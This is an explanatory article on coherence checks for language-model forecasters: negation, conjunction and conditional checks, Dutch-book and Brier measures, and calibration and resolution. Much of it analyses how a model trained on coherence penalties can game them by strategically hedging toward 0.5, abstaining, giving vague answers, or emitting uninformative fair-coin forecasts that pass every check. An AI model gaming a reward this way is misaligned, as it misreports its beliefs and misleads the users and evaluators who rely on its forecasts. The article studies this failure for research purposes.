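# Hedging and noncommittal answers as ways to pass coherence checks

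## Coherence checks and the three kinds of hedging

A coherence check tests whether a forecaster's answers to logically related questions are consistent, without requiring knowledge of the right answers. Suppose a language model gives a probability of 0.5 that SpaceX will land people on Mars by the end of 2030. In a separate session, without access to that answer, it gives a probability of 0.6 that SpaceX will land nobody there by then. Exactly one of the two statements is true, so their probabilities should add up to 1, but these add up to 1.1. This error can be detected today, even though the outcome may not be known for years.

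A better-informed model might have avoided the mistake. A model that knows nothing about rockets would also have avoided it by answering 0.5 both times, declining to answer, or saying each time that much depends on funding and engineering. These last three responses are hedges, or less committed answers: a probability nearer 0.5, an abstention, and a vaguer statement. Researchers now use coherence checks to train language models as well as to evaluate them, so it is important to know which hedged answers pass.

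### Why check answers against each other

People usually grade an answer by comparing it with the correct one. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked at cases where nobody has the correct answer. For example, no human can judge chess positions as well as a superhuman engine, forecasts concern events that have not happened yet, and a court that jails a defendant never learns whether that person would have reoffended if released.

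They propose using what people do know, which is how the right answers must relate to each other. If a person can verify that one chess position mirrors another, or that one event implies another, then the right answers must be related in a corresponding way. If a system's answers are not, at least one of them is wrong, although the check does not show which. Such checks found errors in Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess engine, which changed its estimate of a player's winning chances by as much as 69% when Fluri and colleagues rotated or mirrored the board in ways that do not affect the game.

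Failing a coherence check proves that there is an error somewhere, but passing one proves very little, because many wrong answers are also consistent with each other. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) note in their survey, *Consistency in Language Models*, that a model can be internally consistent and factually incorrect.

Forecasting is the most natural use for such checks, because the right answers arrive too late to be useful. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built 3,000 checks from questions whose outcomes will be known in 2028. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured the coherence of forecasts for stock returns on single days two, five and ten years ahead.

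### The checks

Write F(P) for the probability that a forecaster gives to the statement P. Paleka and colleagues use ten checks. These five cover the basic logical relations:

| Check | Questions | Condition | Answers that fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negation | P; not-P | F(P) + F(not-P) = 1 | 0.5 and 0.6 |
| Paraphrase | P; Q, which asks the same thing in other words | F(P) = F(Q) | 0.7 and 0.4 |
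| Consequence | P; Q, where P implies Q | F(P) ≤ F(Q) | 0.5 and 0.4 |
| Conjunction | P; Q; P-and-Q | max(F(P) + F(Q) − 1, 0) ≤ F(P-and-Q) ≤ min(F(P), F(Q)) | 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 |
| Conditional probability | P; Q given P; P-and-Q | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P-and-Q) | 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 |

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the consequence check with an election. A candidate who wins by at least 5% of the vote has also won by at least 1%, so a forecaster who assigns a probability of 0.50 to the larger margin and 0.40 to the smaller one has made a mistake.

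The conjunction check sets upper and lower bounds on the probability that two events both happen. Let P be "the United States passes a law on the use of AI in energy management before 2028" and Q be "Canada adopts a national AI policy before 2028", and suppose the forecasts are 0.7 and 0.6. The probability of both can't exceed 0.6, because both happening can't be more likely than Q alone. It also can't be below 0.3, because P doesn't happen with probability 0.3 and Q doesn't happen with probability 0.4, so the chance that at least one doesn't happen is at most 0.7. An answer of 0.2 therefore fails the check, while anything from 0.3 to 0.6 passes. The conditional check allows only one value. If P has probability 0.5, and Q has probability 0.4 given that P happens, then the probability of both must be exactly 0.2.

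The remaining five checks recombine these ingredients. The expected evidence check, for example, requires today's forecast for P to equal the average of the forecasts one would make after learning whether Q is true, weighted by how likely each outcome is. If the forecast for P would be 0.8 if Q is true and 0.3 if Q is false, and the forecast for Q is 0.5, then today's forecast for P has to be 0.55.

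Forecasts are strictly coherent when a single probability distribution over possible worlds could have produced all of them. Passing one check is a much weaker property. For example, the forecasts 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 in the table would pass a negation check if the forecasts for their negations were 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, but the set would still be incoherent.

### Turning a violation into a number

A pass-or-fail result is too crude for most purposes, so researchers measure how large a violation is. It would be silly to reject a model for putting a candidate at 48% on one run and 50% on the next.

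The simplest measure is the squared gap. For a negation pair, Yuan and colleagues compute (F(P) + F(not-P) − 1)², which is 0.01 for the Mars answers. For a consequence pair, they use the amount by which the forecasts are in the wrong order, or zero if the order is right. This gives 0.10 for the election forecasts above.

The other common measure treats probabilities as prices. At the Mars forecaster's prices, a ticket that pays $1 if people land costs 50 cents, and a ticket that pays $1 if nobody lands costs 60 cents. A bettor who sells the forecaster one of each collects $1.10 and later pays out exactly $1, whether or not people land. Bettors call such a combination a Dutch book. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of forecasts is coherent if and only if no Dutch book against it exists. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes using the size of the best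 Dutch book, per unit staked, as a penalty for evaluating or training models. Here the bettor makes 10 cents on two one-dollar tickets, so the penalty is 0.05. This is also the distance to the nearest coherent forecasts, since lowering each forecast by 0.05, to 0.45 and 0.55, makes them sum to 1.

Because this measure covers a whole set of forecasts at once, it detects every incoherence in the set, including ones that separate checks might miss. Andrews and Sarkar applied it to fifteen models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, using questions about a stock's next-day return. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. For returns ten years ahead, it was about 0.008.

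Paleka and colleagues use a variant in which the bettor trades against a market whose prices move on a logarithmic scale. The pair 0.5 and 0.6 and the pair 0.89 and 0.01 both miss a sum of 1 by 0.10, but the first scores about 0.01 on their measure and the second about 0.057, more than five times as much. A forecaster whose answers vary by a fixed amount from one session to the next could therefore lower its measured violations just by keeping its answers away from 0 and 1.

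### Outcomes, and the training loss

Unlike these measures, accuracy depends on what happens. A probability forecast is a number f between 0 and 1 that states how likely an event is, and the outcome o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the squared difference, (f − o)², usually averaged over many questions, and lower is better. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced the score. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. The score is proper, meaning that a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it believes.

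Two forecasters can be equally coherent but differ widely in accuracy. Suppose one gives the Mars landing a probability of 0.8 and its negation 0.2, while the other gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Both have a coherence violation of zero. If the landing happens, the first forecaster's squared error on it is 0.04 and the second's is 0.64.

To train a model for coherence, a developer adds the coherence violation to the loss the model is already trained to minimize. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, express this in general form as the ordinary training objective plus a weighted function that scores groups of related answers. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, propose coherence as an extra reward in reinforcement learning, because a model can earn the reward for a yes-or-no outcome without reasoning properly.

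Yuan and colleagues built a working version by training a small model to revise GPT-5.1's forecasts. The loss had three terms of roughly equal weight: the Brier score, the coherence violations, and a term that kept the revised forecasts close to the old ones. The Brier score covered only the original questions, whose outcomes they knew. The other two terms also covered several related questions that another model had written around each original. On new questions, squared negation violations fell by 89% and the Brier score improved by 9.3%. When they removed the violation term and trained again, violations fell by much less, but the Brier score improved by 9.7%, which differs from 9.3% by well within noise. The violation term seems to have made the forecasts more coherent but not noticeably more accurate.

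One reason to expect this is that a violation shows that some forecast must change, but not which one. In the earlier election example, the forecasts were 0.40 for a win by at least 1% and 0.50 for a win by at least 5%. The smallest repair sets both to 0.45. If the true probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, both forecasts have improved. If they are 0.40 and 0.30, the first forecast was already right and the repair has made it worse. When outcomes are missing, any change that closes the gap satisfies the violation term equally well, and moving forecasts toward the middle is one such change.

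### Three ways to hedge

**Moving probabilities toward 0.5**, even slightly, lowers the loss on an incoherent negation pair, although the forecaster has learned nothing. For example, forecasts of 0.9 for a statement and 0.3 for its negation sum to 1.2 instead of 1. Moving each halfway to 0.5 gives 0.7 and 0.4, which sum to 1.1. This halves the gap and cuts the squared gap to a quarter. In general, keeping a fraction k of each forecast's distance from 0.5 multiplies the squared gap by k². At k = 0, both answers are 0.5 and the pair passes perfectly, as a constant 0.5 also does on most of the other checks.

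Because language models tend to hedge yes-or-no forecasts toward 0.5, Yuan and colleagues tried the reverse as a baseline, pushing GPT-5.1's forecasts away from 0.5 with a fixed formula that turns 0.70 into about 0.81. Violations of the sum-to-one checks rose by 28%, as expected from the arithmetic. The Brier score also got 1.7% worse, so the model's caution on these questions was probably not excessive overall, or at least not in a way that a single formula could correct.

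**Abstention.** The model answers "I don't know" to both Mars questions. Whether this passes depends on how the developer wrote the check. One of the scoring functions that Pres and colleagues suggest gives 0 if two answers are factually consistent and −1 otherwise. Two abstentions get the full score of 0 because they assert nothing and so are consistent. They fail a stricter rule in the same paper, which requires contradictory answers to contradictory statements. A developer can also refuse to accept abstentions. Andrews and Sarkar re-sent any query that the model refused until it returned a number. Under that procedure, the model can't answer "I don't know", but it can still answer 0.5.

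**Vague answers.** When asked whether SpaceX will land people on Mars by the end of 2030, the model says that a landing is possible if development goes well. When asked whether SpaceX will fail to do so, it says that delays are a real possibility. Both statements are true whatever happens. According to Novikova and colleagues, researchers typically check free-text answers by running an automatic measure of similarity, entailment or contradiction over pairs of answers and averaging the results. A contradiction measure finds no conflict between the two answers about Mars. Vague answers are harder to rule out than abstention because there is no single phrase to forbid and vagueness comes in degrees.

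Pres and colleagues, who argue for training on consistency, acknowledge that models may converge on overly conservative behavior that trivially avoids contradiction. They suggest combining such training with objectives that reward helpfulness and specificity.

Some hedging is correct. A forecaster that answers 0.5 because its evidence is evenly balanced is reporting real uncertainty. A forecaster that believes 0.8 but answers 0.5 to get a better reward is hedging strategically, which means hedging more than its belief warrants.

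On a question without an outcome, both forecasters give the same number, so a penalty on 0.5 affects them equally. Coherence also doesn't prevent the opposite fault, false confidence. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by 150% is coherent. If penalties push a model that knows nothing hard enough away from 0.5, it could likewise give confident answers that are consistent with each other but wrong. Can added penalties remove the benefit of hedging without rewarding false confidence?

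## Coherent forecasts that carry no information

Before adding penalties to a training objective, a developer should know how much hedging the coherence checks already catch. Some catch quite a lot, but a forecaster who knows nothing about the events can still pass every possible check.

### Answering 0.5 to everything

The simplest ignorant forecaster answers 0.5 to every question. The table below shows how this forecaster and a second one, explained later, that treats events as tosses of fair coins do on the ten checks of Paleka and colleagues.

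| Check | Condition | Constant 0.5 | Fair coins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negation | F(P) + F(not-P) = 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, passes | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |
| Paraphrase | F(P) = F(Q) | 0.5 = 0.5, passes | 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Consequence | F(P) ≤ F(Q), where P implies Q | 0.5 ≤ 0.5, passes | 0.25 ≤ 0.5 |
| Conjunction | max(F(P) + F(Q) − 1, 0) ≤ F(P-and-Q) ≤ min(F(P), F(Q)) | 0 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 0.5, passes | 0 ≤ 0.25 ≤ 0.5 |
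| Disjunction | max(F(P), F(Q)) ≤ F(P-or-Q) ≤ min(1, F(P) + F(Q)) | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 1, passes | 0.5 ≤ 0.75 ≤ 1 |
| And-or | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P-or-Q) + F(P-and-Q) | 1 = 1, passes | 1 = 0.75 + 0.25 |
| Expected evidence | F(P) = F(P given Q) × F(Q) + F(P given not-Q) × (1 − F(Q)) | 0.5 = 0.25 + 0.25, passes | 0.5 = 0.25 + 0.25 |
| But | F(P-or-Q) = F(P) + F(Q-but-not-P) | 0.5 against 1, **fails** | 0.75 = 0.5 + 0.25 |
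| Conditional | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P-and-Q) | 0.25 against 0.5, **fails** | 0.25 = 0.25 |
| Double conditional | F(P) × F(Q given P) × F(R given P-and-Q) = F(P-and-Q-and-R) | 0.125 against 0.5, **fails** | 0.125 = 0.125 |

The constant forecaster, which always answers 0.5, passes seven checks and fails three. Paleka and colleagues mention three of the passes (negation, paraphrase and expected evidence). It fails the "but" check because that check requires two probabilities to add up to a single probability, and 0.5 + 0.5 is not 0.5. It fails the two conditional checks because they require a product of probabilities to equal a single probability, and multiplying halves gives less than 0.5.

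Paleka and colleagues measure incoherence by the profit that a bettor can guarantee against a logarithmic market. A program that prints 0.5 without reading the question scores 0.170 on the "but" check, 0.069 on the conditional check, 0.185 on the double conditional check and zero on the other seven, for an average of 0.042. By this measure it is more coherent than OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models of 2024, which averaged 0.06 on the same ten checks, but less coherent than GPT-4o-mini, which averaged 0.030.

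### Fair coins

Paleka and colleagues thought that passing a variety of checks in combination would be difficult without a consistent world model. The fair-coin forecaster is a counterexample, unless "consistent world model" is defined very loosely.

This forecaster treats every basic question as a separate fair coin toss. It assigns 0.5 each to P and Q, 0.25 to both happening, 0.75 to at least one happening, and 0.25 to Q without P. Q given P stays at 0.5 because the tosses are independent. For the consequence check, the forecaster has to recognize that the narrower event is the wider one plus a further condition, which it treats as another toss. It therefore assigns 0.5 to a win by at least 1% and 0.25 to a win by at least 5%.

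This forecaster passes all ten checks exactly. In the earlier example about AI legislation, it would give 0.5 to the American law, 0.5 to the Canadian policy and 0.25 to both happening. It would give the same three numbers for a Mars landing and a Swiss referendum on joining the European Union. On the basic questions, where it answers 0.5, its Brier score is 0.25 whatever happens.

The expectation still holds in a literal sense, because the fair-coin forecaster has a consistent model of a world, though not of the real one.

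### Why an eleventh check would not help

De Finetti's theorem, which the previous section introduced as the basis for measuring incoherence by Dutch books, shows that developers cannot catch the fair coins by writing more checks.

Take any set of questions and list every possible world that they can distinguish. Two unrelated yes-or-no questions give four worlds, and ten give 1,024. Assign each world a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and let the forecast for a statement be the total weight of the worlds in which it is true. Nobody can build a Dutch book against such forecasts. At those prices, every bet has an average profit of zero if one averages over the worlds with the forecaster's own weights, and so does every combination of bets. A combination that averages zero can't make money in every world. (Conditional questions fit the same argument, provided that the bettor gets a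 refund when the condition fails.)

This argument holds whether or not the weights match reality, so equal weights on all worlds produce forecasts as coherent as those from the best forecaster's weights.

The search for the best Dutch book detects every incoherence in a set of answers, so a model that passes can't fail any other coherence test of the same answers. Andrews presents this as the main attraction of the approach. It also means that if an ignorant forecaster passes, no stricter coherence test of those answers can catch it. Andrews says that "coherence is not enough" and proposes the penalty as a supplement to other training signals.

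Paleka and colleagues recognized that a model trained on consistency might learn to score well without forecasting any better, so they proposed training it against an adversary that looks for checks the model will fail. This should work against a constant forecast of 0.5, since the adversary would soon settle on the conditional checks. But the theorem implies that it won't work against the fair-coin forecasts, because they don't fail any checks.

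### What an ignorant forecaster still has to understand

The fair-coin forecaster takes some work to build. It has to infer from the wording how questions relate to each other, in separate sessions where it can't see its other answers.

Some relations between questions are easy to spot from the wording, such as a conjunction that begins "Will both of the following occur". Others require outside knowledge. Suppose three candidates are running in an election and a developer asks whether each will win. A forecaster that treats each question as a separate coin flip answers 0.5 every time, and its probabilities add up to 1.5. To pass without favoring a candidate, it must know that there are exactly three candidates and that only one can win, and answer one third each time. If the developer then asks whether a woman will win, the forecaster must also know which candidates are women.

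It must also divide up the possibilities in the same way every time. If two of the three candidates belong to one party, a forecaster that splits probability evenly among the candidates gives that party two thirds, while one that splits it evenly between the two parties gives it one half. Either answer is a reasonable way to express ignorance, but a forecaster that gives both is incoherent.

Current models seem to have trouble making the probabilities of three or more mutually exclusive outcomes sum to 1. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.1's forecasts on such sets had an average squared gap of 0.224, which means that the sums typically missed 1 by almost a half. On negation pairs, the average was 0.047. The sets were also harder to write than the negations. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote both, and a language model judge rejected 35 of 404 sets but only 1 of 1,581 negations.

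Coherence checks test whether a model understands what the questions mean and keeps its answers consistent with each other, not whether it knows how likely the events are. Andrews and Sarkar found that the incoherence of GPT-OSS-120B almost vanished when they put all the related questions into a single query. The model presumably knew no more about the stock market in that condition than in the others, but it could see its other answers.

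### Hedging part of the way

A model in training would probably move toward a constant 0.5 or fair coins in small steps rather than jump there, so the outcome depends on whether training rewards a small step in that direction.

On negation pairs it does, as the previous section showed, and the same arithmetic applies to paraphrases. The profit measure adds a second discount, because it charges less for the same gap near the middle. Paleka and colleagues also offer an alternative, which they call the frequentist measure, and it has the same slope in a milder form:

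| Forecasts for P and not-P | Sum | Profit measure | Frequentist measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 1.10 | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| 0.9 and 0.2 | 1.10 | 0.020 | 0.200 |
| 0.98 and 0.12 | 1.10 | 0.045 | 0.281 |

The frequentist measure starts from an imaginary forecaster that simulates the world many times and reports how often the event occurred. Such estimates scatter around the true probability p with a variance proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest at 0.5. The measure therefore divides the gap by the amount of scatter one would expect:

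|F(P) + F(not-P) − 1| / √(F(P)(1 − F(P)) + F(not-P)(1 − F(not-P)) + 0.001)

The small constant prevents division by zero. The frequentist measure doubles from the top row of the table to the bottom, while the profit measure rises by a factor of 4.5. For small gaps, the profit is roughly half the square of the frequentist measure, so the two rank negation pairs in nearly the same order and switching between them changes little.

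The slope is reasonable because a forecaster that wavers between 0.02 and 0.12 is making a sixfold error about a rare event, while one that wavers between 0.5 and 0.6 is not far off either way. But it has a large effect on a hedger's score. Moving forecasts of 0.98 and 0.12 halfway to 0.5 gives 0.74 and 0.31. This reduces the profit measure from 0.045 to 0.003, about a fifteenth of its original value, but reduces the squared gap only to a quarter. The pass mark also favors forecasts near 0.5. At the threshold of 0.01 that Paleka and colleagues set, 0.5 and 0.59 pass with an excess of 0.09, while 0.98 and 0.06 fail with an excess of only 0.04.

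Moving forecasts toward 0.5 does not help on every check. The "but" check requires the probabilities of P and of Q without P to add up to the probability of P-or-Q. Forecasts of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 pass. Moved halfway to 0.5, they become 0.4, 0.3 and 0.45, and the first two add up to 0.7 instead of 0.45. In general, if three forecasts pass this check and each is then moved to a fraction k of its original distance from 0.5, the sum of the first two exceeds the third by (1 − k)/2.

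A coherence check can in principle reveal hedging if it has more plus terms than minus terms. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two LLaMA-2 models about 24 pairs of weather and political events, and combined the answers into sums and differences that should equal zero. When an expression has as many plus terms as minus terms, as in P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B), a pull toward 0.5 cancels out. One extra plus term leaves an error of up to 0.5, and two leave an error of up to 1. All four models' errors grew with the number of extra plus terms, as people's do, and the larger models had smaller errors.

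Zhu and Griffiths explain the pattern with a model of a forecaster that combines a small sample of evidence with a prior centred on 0.5. They note that a rival theory, in which noise corrupts the evidence, also fits the pattern. Under either theory, this hedging looks like a by-product of ordinary training, since nobody had rewarded these models for coherence.

Moving forecasts toward the fair-coin answer is a better hedge than moving them toward 0.5. The Dutch-book profit that Andrews and Sarkar compute is a convex function of the forecasts, so averaging a model's repeated answers can't raise the profit above the average for the separate answers. Convexity also means that mixing any forecasts with a coherent set lowers the profit at least in proportion to the weight on the coherent set. If a forecaster reports an equal mix of its own opinion and the fair-coin answer, the bettor can make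 at most half the original profit, whatever set of events the bettor picks. A training penalty based on this profit therefore falls with each step from any incoherent forecasts toward the fair-coin answer.

### Whether coherent models forecast better

Coherence can still be a useful sign of accuracy among models not trained to pass the checks. Paleka and colleagues tested this with up to fifteen forecasters built on eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 questions based on news articles, all with known outcomes.

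By the profit measure, violations of the conditional check correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on the first set and 0.71 on the second, so forecasters that violated the check less also tended to be more accurate. For the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the second set, the news questions, forecasters with smaller violations were, if anything, less accurate.

On the news questions, the three checks that a constant forecast of 0.5 fails have the highest correlations: the double conditional (0.75), the conditional (0.71) and the "but" check (0.63). The conjunction check is next at 0.54, and none of the other six exceeds 0.21. One possible explanation is that cautious but poor forecasters do well on the checks that caution satisfies, so only the remaining checks separate good forecasters from bad ones. The forecasting-site questions only partly support this, because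 the two conditional checks again rank highest but the "but" check falls to 0.20. With so few forecasters, several of them variants of the same model, a correlation below about 0.5 could easily be chance.

For comparison, the models' error rates on MMLU, a general exam benchmark, correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38 on the same two sets. Stronger models tend to do better on every task, and Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that this accounts for part of their result.

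For training, it matters more what happens when someone makes a forecaster more coherent on purpose. Paleka and colleagues tried this by correcting GPT-4o-mini's forecasts. Given a question, their program wrote a related one, such as its negation, obtained forecasts for both, and replaced them with the consistent values that a bettor would have used to profit from any inconsistency. It then repeated this on the corrected forecasts, up to four times. For expected evidence, each round used a new related question instead. The table gives the results on the news questions after four rounds, measured by profit.

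| Correction | Violation on the corrected check | Conditional check | Average of ten checks | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 to 0.004 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 to 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.036 to 0.003; 0.013 to 0.001 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 to 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

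Each correction reduced violations on the check it targeted. The negation correction cut negation violations by almost 90%, but it made the forecasts less accurate and doubled violations on the conditional check and the "but" check (the latter from 0.053 to 0.107). The forecasts seem to have drifted toward 0.5, but that can't be the whole explanation. A constant forecast of 0.5 would give a violation score of only 0.069 on the conditional check, and the corrected forecaster scored 0.131.

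The expected evidence correction did best, improving results on every check and the Brier score. Paleka and colleagues had hoped for this, because the correction adjusts a forecast using other relevant questions. They don't consider the evidence clear, and the experiments were small because of their cost. If the effect is real, the added information may have helped more than the coherence did.

Repairing incoherence does improve accuracy slightly. Zhu and Griffiths cite a proof by the philosophers Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew that for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set is closer to the truth. The Mars forecasts in the previous section were 0.5 for a landing and 0.6 against. Lowering each by 0.05 makes them coherent and cuts the total squared error from 0.61 to 0.605 if people land, and from 0.41 to 0.405 if they don't. The error falls either way, but only by 0.005,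 which is half the square of the 0.1 by which the original forecasts exceeded 1 in total.

More recent results fit this. Yuan and colleagues removed every measured violation from GPT-5.1's forecasts by making the smallest changes that would do so, and the Brier score improved by 2.8%. When they had GPT-5.1 reconcile the forecasts itself, this also removed every violation, but the Brier score got 4.0% worse. Their trained model, which was given the reasoning behind each forecast, improved the score by 9.3%. When they trained on the numbers alone, violations still fell by about 80%, but the score improved by only 2.7%. Most of the trained model's gain in accuracy seems to have come from the evidence in the reasoning.

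Training a model for accuracy to make it more coherent works somewhat better than the reverse. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a small model, OpenForecaster-8B, that was trained on the outcomes of past questions. Across the ten checks, its violations by the profit measure were 15% lower than those of the model it started from, and 75% lower on the conjunction check, although it was not trained on coherence. Its negation consistency got worse. Some improvement is expected, since an accurate forecaster has to be roughly coherent.

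### A stricter test on stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar showed models a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked where the next day's return would fall, using four ranges: below −1 standard deviation, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and above 1. Combining the ranges in every possible way gives 14 questions, which they asked in separate sessions. To measure the whole set of forecasts at once, they used a linear program to search all combinations of bets for the largest guaranteed profit.

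In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to the range from −1 to 0, 0.3833 to the range from 0 to 1, and 0.8167 to the two ranges together. A bettor who buys bets on the first two ranges and sells a bet on the combined range makes about 0.011 per unit staked.

Richer logical relations between questions made the models less coherent. When Andrews and Sarkar added questions about two stocks jointly, the profit a bettor could make against GPT-OSS-120B rose by 0.0024, more than the entire profit in the basic test. Adding questions also gives a bettor more opportunities to profit, so they compared sets of equal size. Sets with tighter logical links were still more exploitable, by 0.0010 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days.

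A forecaster that knows nothing about the stocks can easily stay coherent. It can give each of a stock's four ranges a probability of 0.25 and add these to answer other questions, so that two ranges get 0.5 and three get 0.75. For two stocks, it gives each of the 16 joint outcomes 1/16. No set of bets against it guarantees a profit, however many stocks or days the developer adds. The extra relations make coherence harder only for forecasters that have opinions about the stocks.

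A constant forecast of 0.5 fails the basic test. Four exclusive ranges at 0.5 each add up to 2, and the guaranteed profit from betting against the forecaster is 0.25, compared with 0.199 for the least coherent of the fifteen models. But the forecaster that counts ranges is more coherent than all fifteen, and its Brier score over the 14 questions is always 3/14, or 0.214. The models scored between 0.197 and 0.216, so it would also have been more accurate than at least one of them.

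The fifteen models' rankings by coherence and by accuracy agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The ignorant forecaster, however, would have ranked first on coherence and near the bottom on accuracy.

Other results suggest why training on coherence alone might push a model toward forecasts that carry no information. Telling GPT-OSS-120B the company's name raised the profit slightly, and adding a news headline raised it a lot. Irrelevant remarks, such as a note that the user's phone battery was at 70%, also raised it. A model can avoid these errors by ignoring the remarks, but ignoring the news works equally well.

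Such indifference doesn't worsen accuracy scores on these questions much either, because daily returns are so hard to predict. If returns followed a normal distribution, a forecaster that always gave the four ranges probabilities of 0.16, 0.34, 0.34 and 0.16 would have an expected Brier score of about 0.205, in the middle of the range for the fifteen models. Its forecasts would be coherent and right about stocks in general, but they would have no resolution, since they would be the same for every stock on every day.

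## Calibration, resolution, sharpness and refinement

Forecasts can match the observed frequencies and still be useless for telling one stock from another. Meteorologists encountered this problem decades ago and developed separate measures for different qualities of a forecast. Hedging worsens a forecast's scores on some of these measures and leaves others unchanged.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is calibrated, about 80% of the statements they give a probability of 0.8 should turn out true. Resolution is how much the observed frequencies differ between groups of questions that got different forecasts. Sharpness is how far forecasts are from the uncommitted middle, regardless of the outcomes. Refinement ranks calibrated forecasters by how much information their forecasts carry.

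### Four forecasters

Suppose that 100 questions now have known outcomes, and 30 of the statements turned out to be true.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Average distance from 0.5 | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even odds | 0.5 on every question | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Base rate | 0.3 on every question | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Informed | 0.8 on 30 questions (24 true), 6/70 on the other 70 (6 true) | 0.38 | 0 | 0.107 | 0.103 |
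| Random | 0.9 on 50 questions (15 true), 0.1 on the other 50 (15 true) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.41 |

The random forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 0.9 and 0.1. It is the sharpest of the four forecasters and by far the least accurate.

All four can be coherent. If the questions have no logical connection to each other, any 100 probabilities are coherent. The argument for the fair-coin forecaster in the previous section still applies, because the coins can have any bias. If someone asks the random forecaster about an event and its negation in separate sessions, it has to arrive at the same toss both times. It could do this by using a fixed rule, such as whether the name of the event has an even number of letters.

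Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a coherent forecaster expects to be well calibrated. The random forecaster expects 90% of the statements it rates at 0.9 to be true, but only 30% are.

### Splitting the Brier score

The meteorologist Allan Murphy introduced the standard way of separating these properties in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). His method groups the questions by the forecast they received. Group k contains n_k of the N questions, all with forecast f_k, and a share o_k of its statements turned out true. The share of all statements that were true is ō, which is 0.3 here.

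Within a group, the average squared error is o_k(1 − f_k)² + (1 − o_k)f_k². Multiplying this out and rearranging gives (f_k − o_k)² + o_k(1 − o_k). The first part is the cost of stating the wrong frequency. The second part would remain even if the forecaster had stated the right one. Averaged over all the groups, the second part equals ō(1 − ō) minus the variance of the groups' frequencies around ō. The result is:

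Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability = Σ (n_k/N)(f_k − o_k)²
- Resolution = Σ (n_k/N)(o_k − ō)²
- Uncertainty = ō(1 − ō)

Despite its name, reliability measures error, so lower is better. Uncertainty depends only on the questions and is 0.21 for all four forecasters. The informed forecaster's resolution is 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × (0.086 − 0.3)² = 0.107, and its Brier score is 0 − 0.107 + 0.21 = 0.103.

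Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, explains the terms more simply by recalibrating the forecasts, which means replacing each one with the frequency observed when the forecaster gave it. Reliability is how much this improves the score, and resolution is how much better the recalibrated forecasts score than always quoting the base rate. Recalibrating the random forecaster turns both 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.3. This improves its score by 0.20, to 0.21, the same as the base-rate forecaster's.

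Resolution depends on how well the forecasts separate likely questions from unlikely ones, not on the probabilities they assign. If the informed forecaster had said 0.1 on its 30 likely questions and 0.9 on the other 70, its resolution would still be 0.107, but its Brier score would be 0.71.

The names vary in the literature. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) follows an older convention in which "sharpness" means uncertainty minus resolution, so it depends on outcomes. According to the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021), that quantity has also been called "refinement loss" and "resolution".

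### Refinement

The decomposition above is for the Brier score. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends it to every strictly proper score, meaning one for which only an honest report is best. In *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) asked whether one calibrated forecaster can be better than another under every such score.

DeGroot and Fienberg compare calibrated forecasters using a relation called refinement. Forecaster A is at least as refined as forecaster B if someone could use only A's forecasts and random numbers to produce calibrated forecasts with the same distribution as B's. For example, anyone can turn the informed forecaster's answers into the base-rate forecaster's by ignoring them and writing 0.3 each time, but nobody can do the reverse. The base-rate forecaster is the least refined of all calibrated forecasters,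 and they call it "clearly useless".

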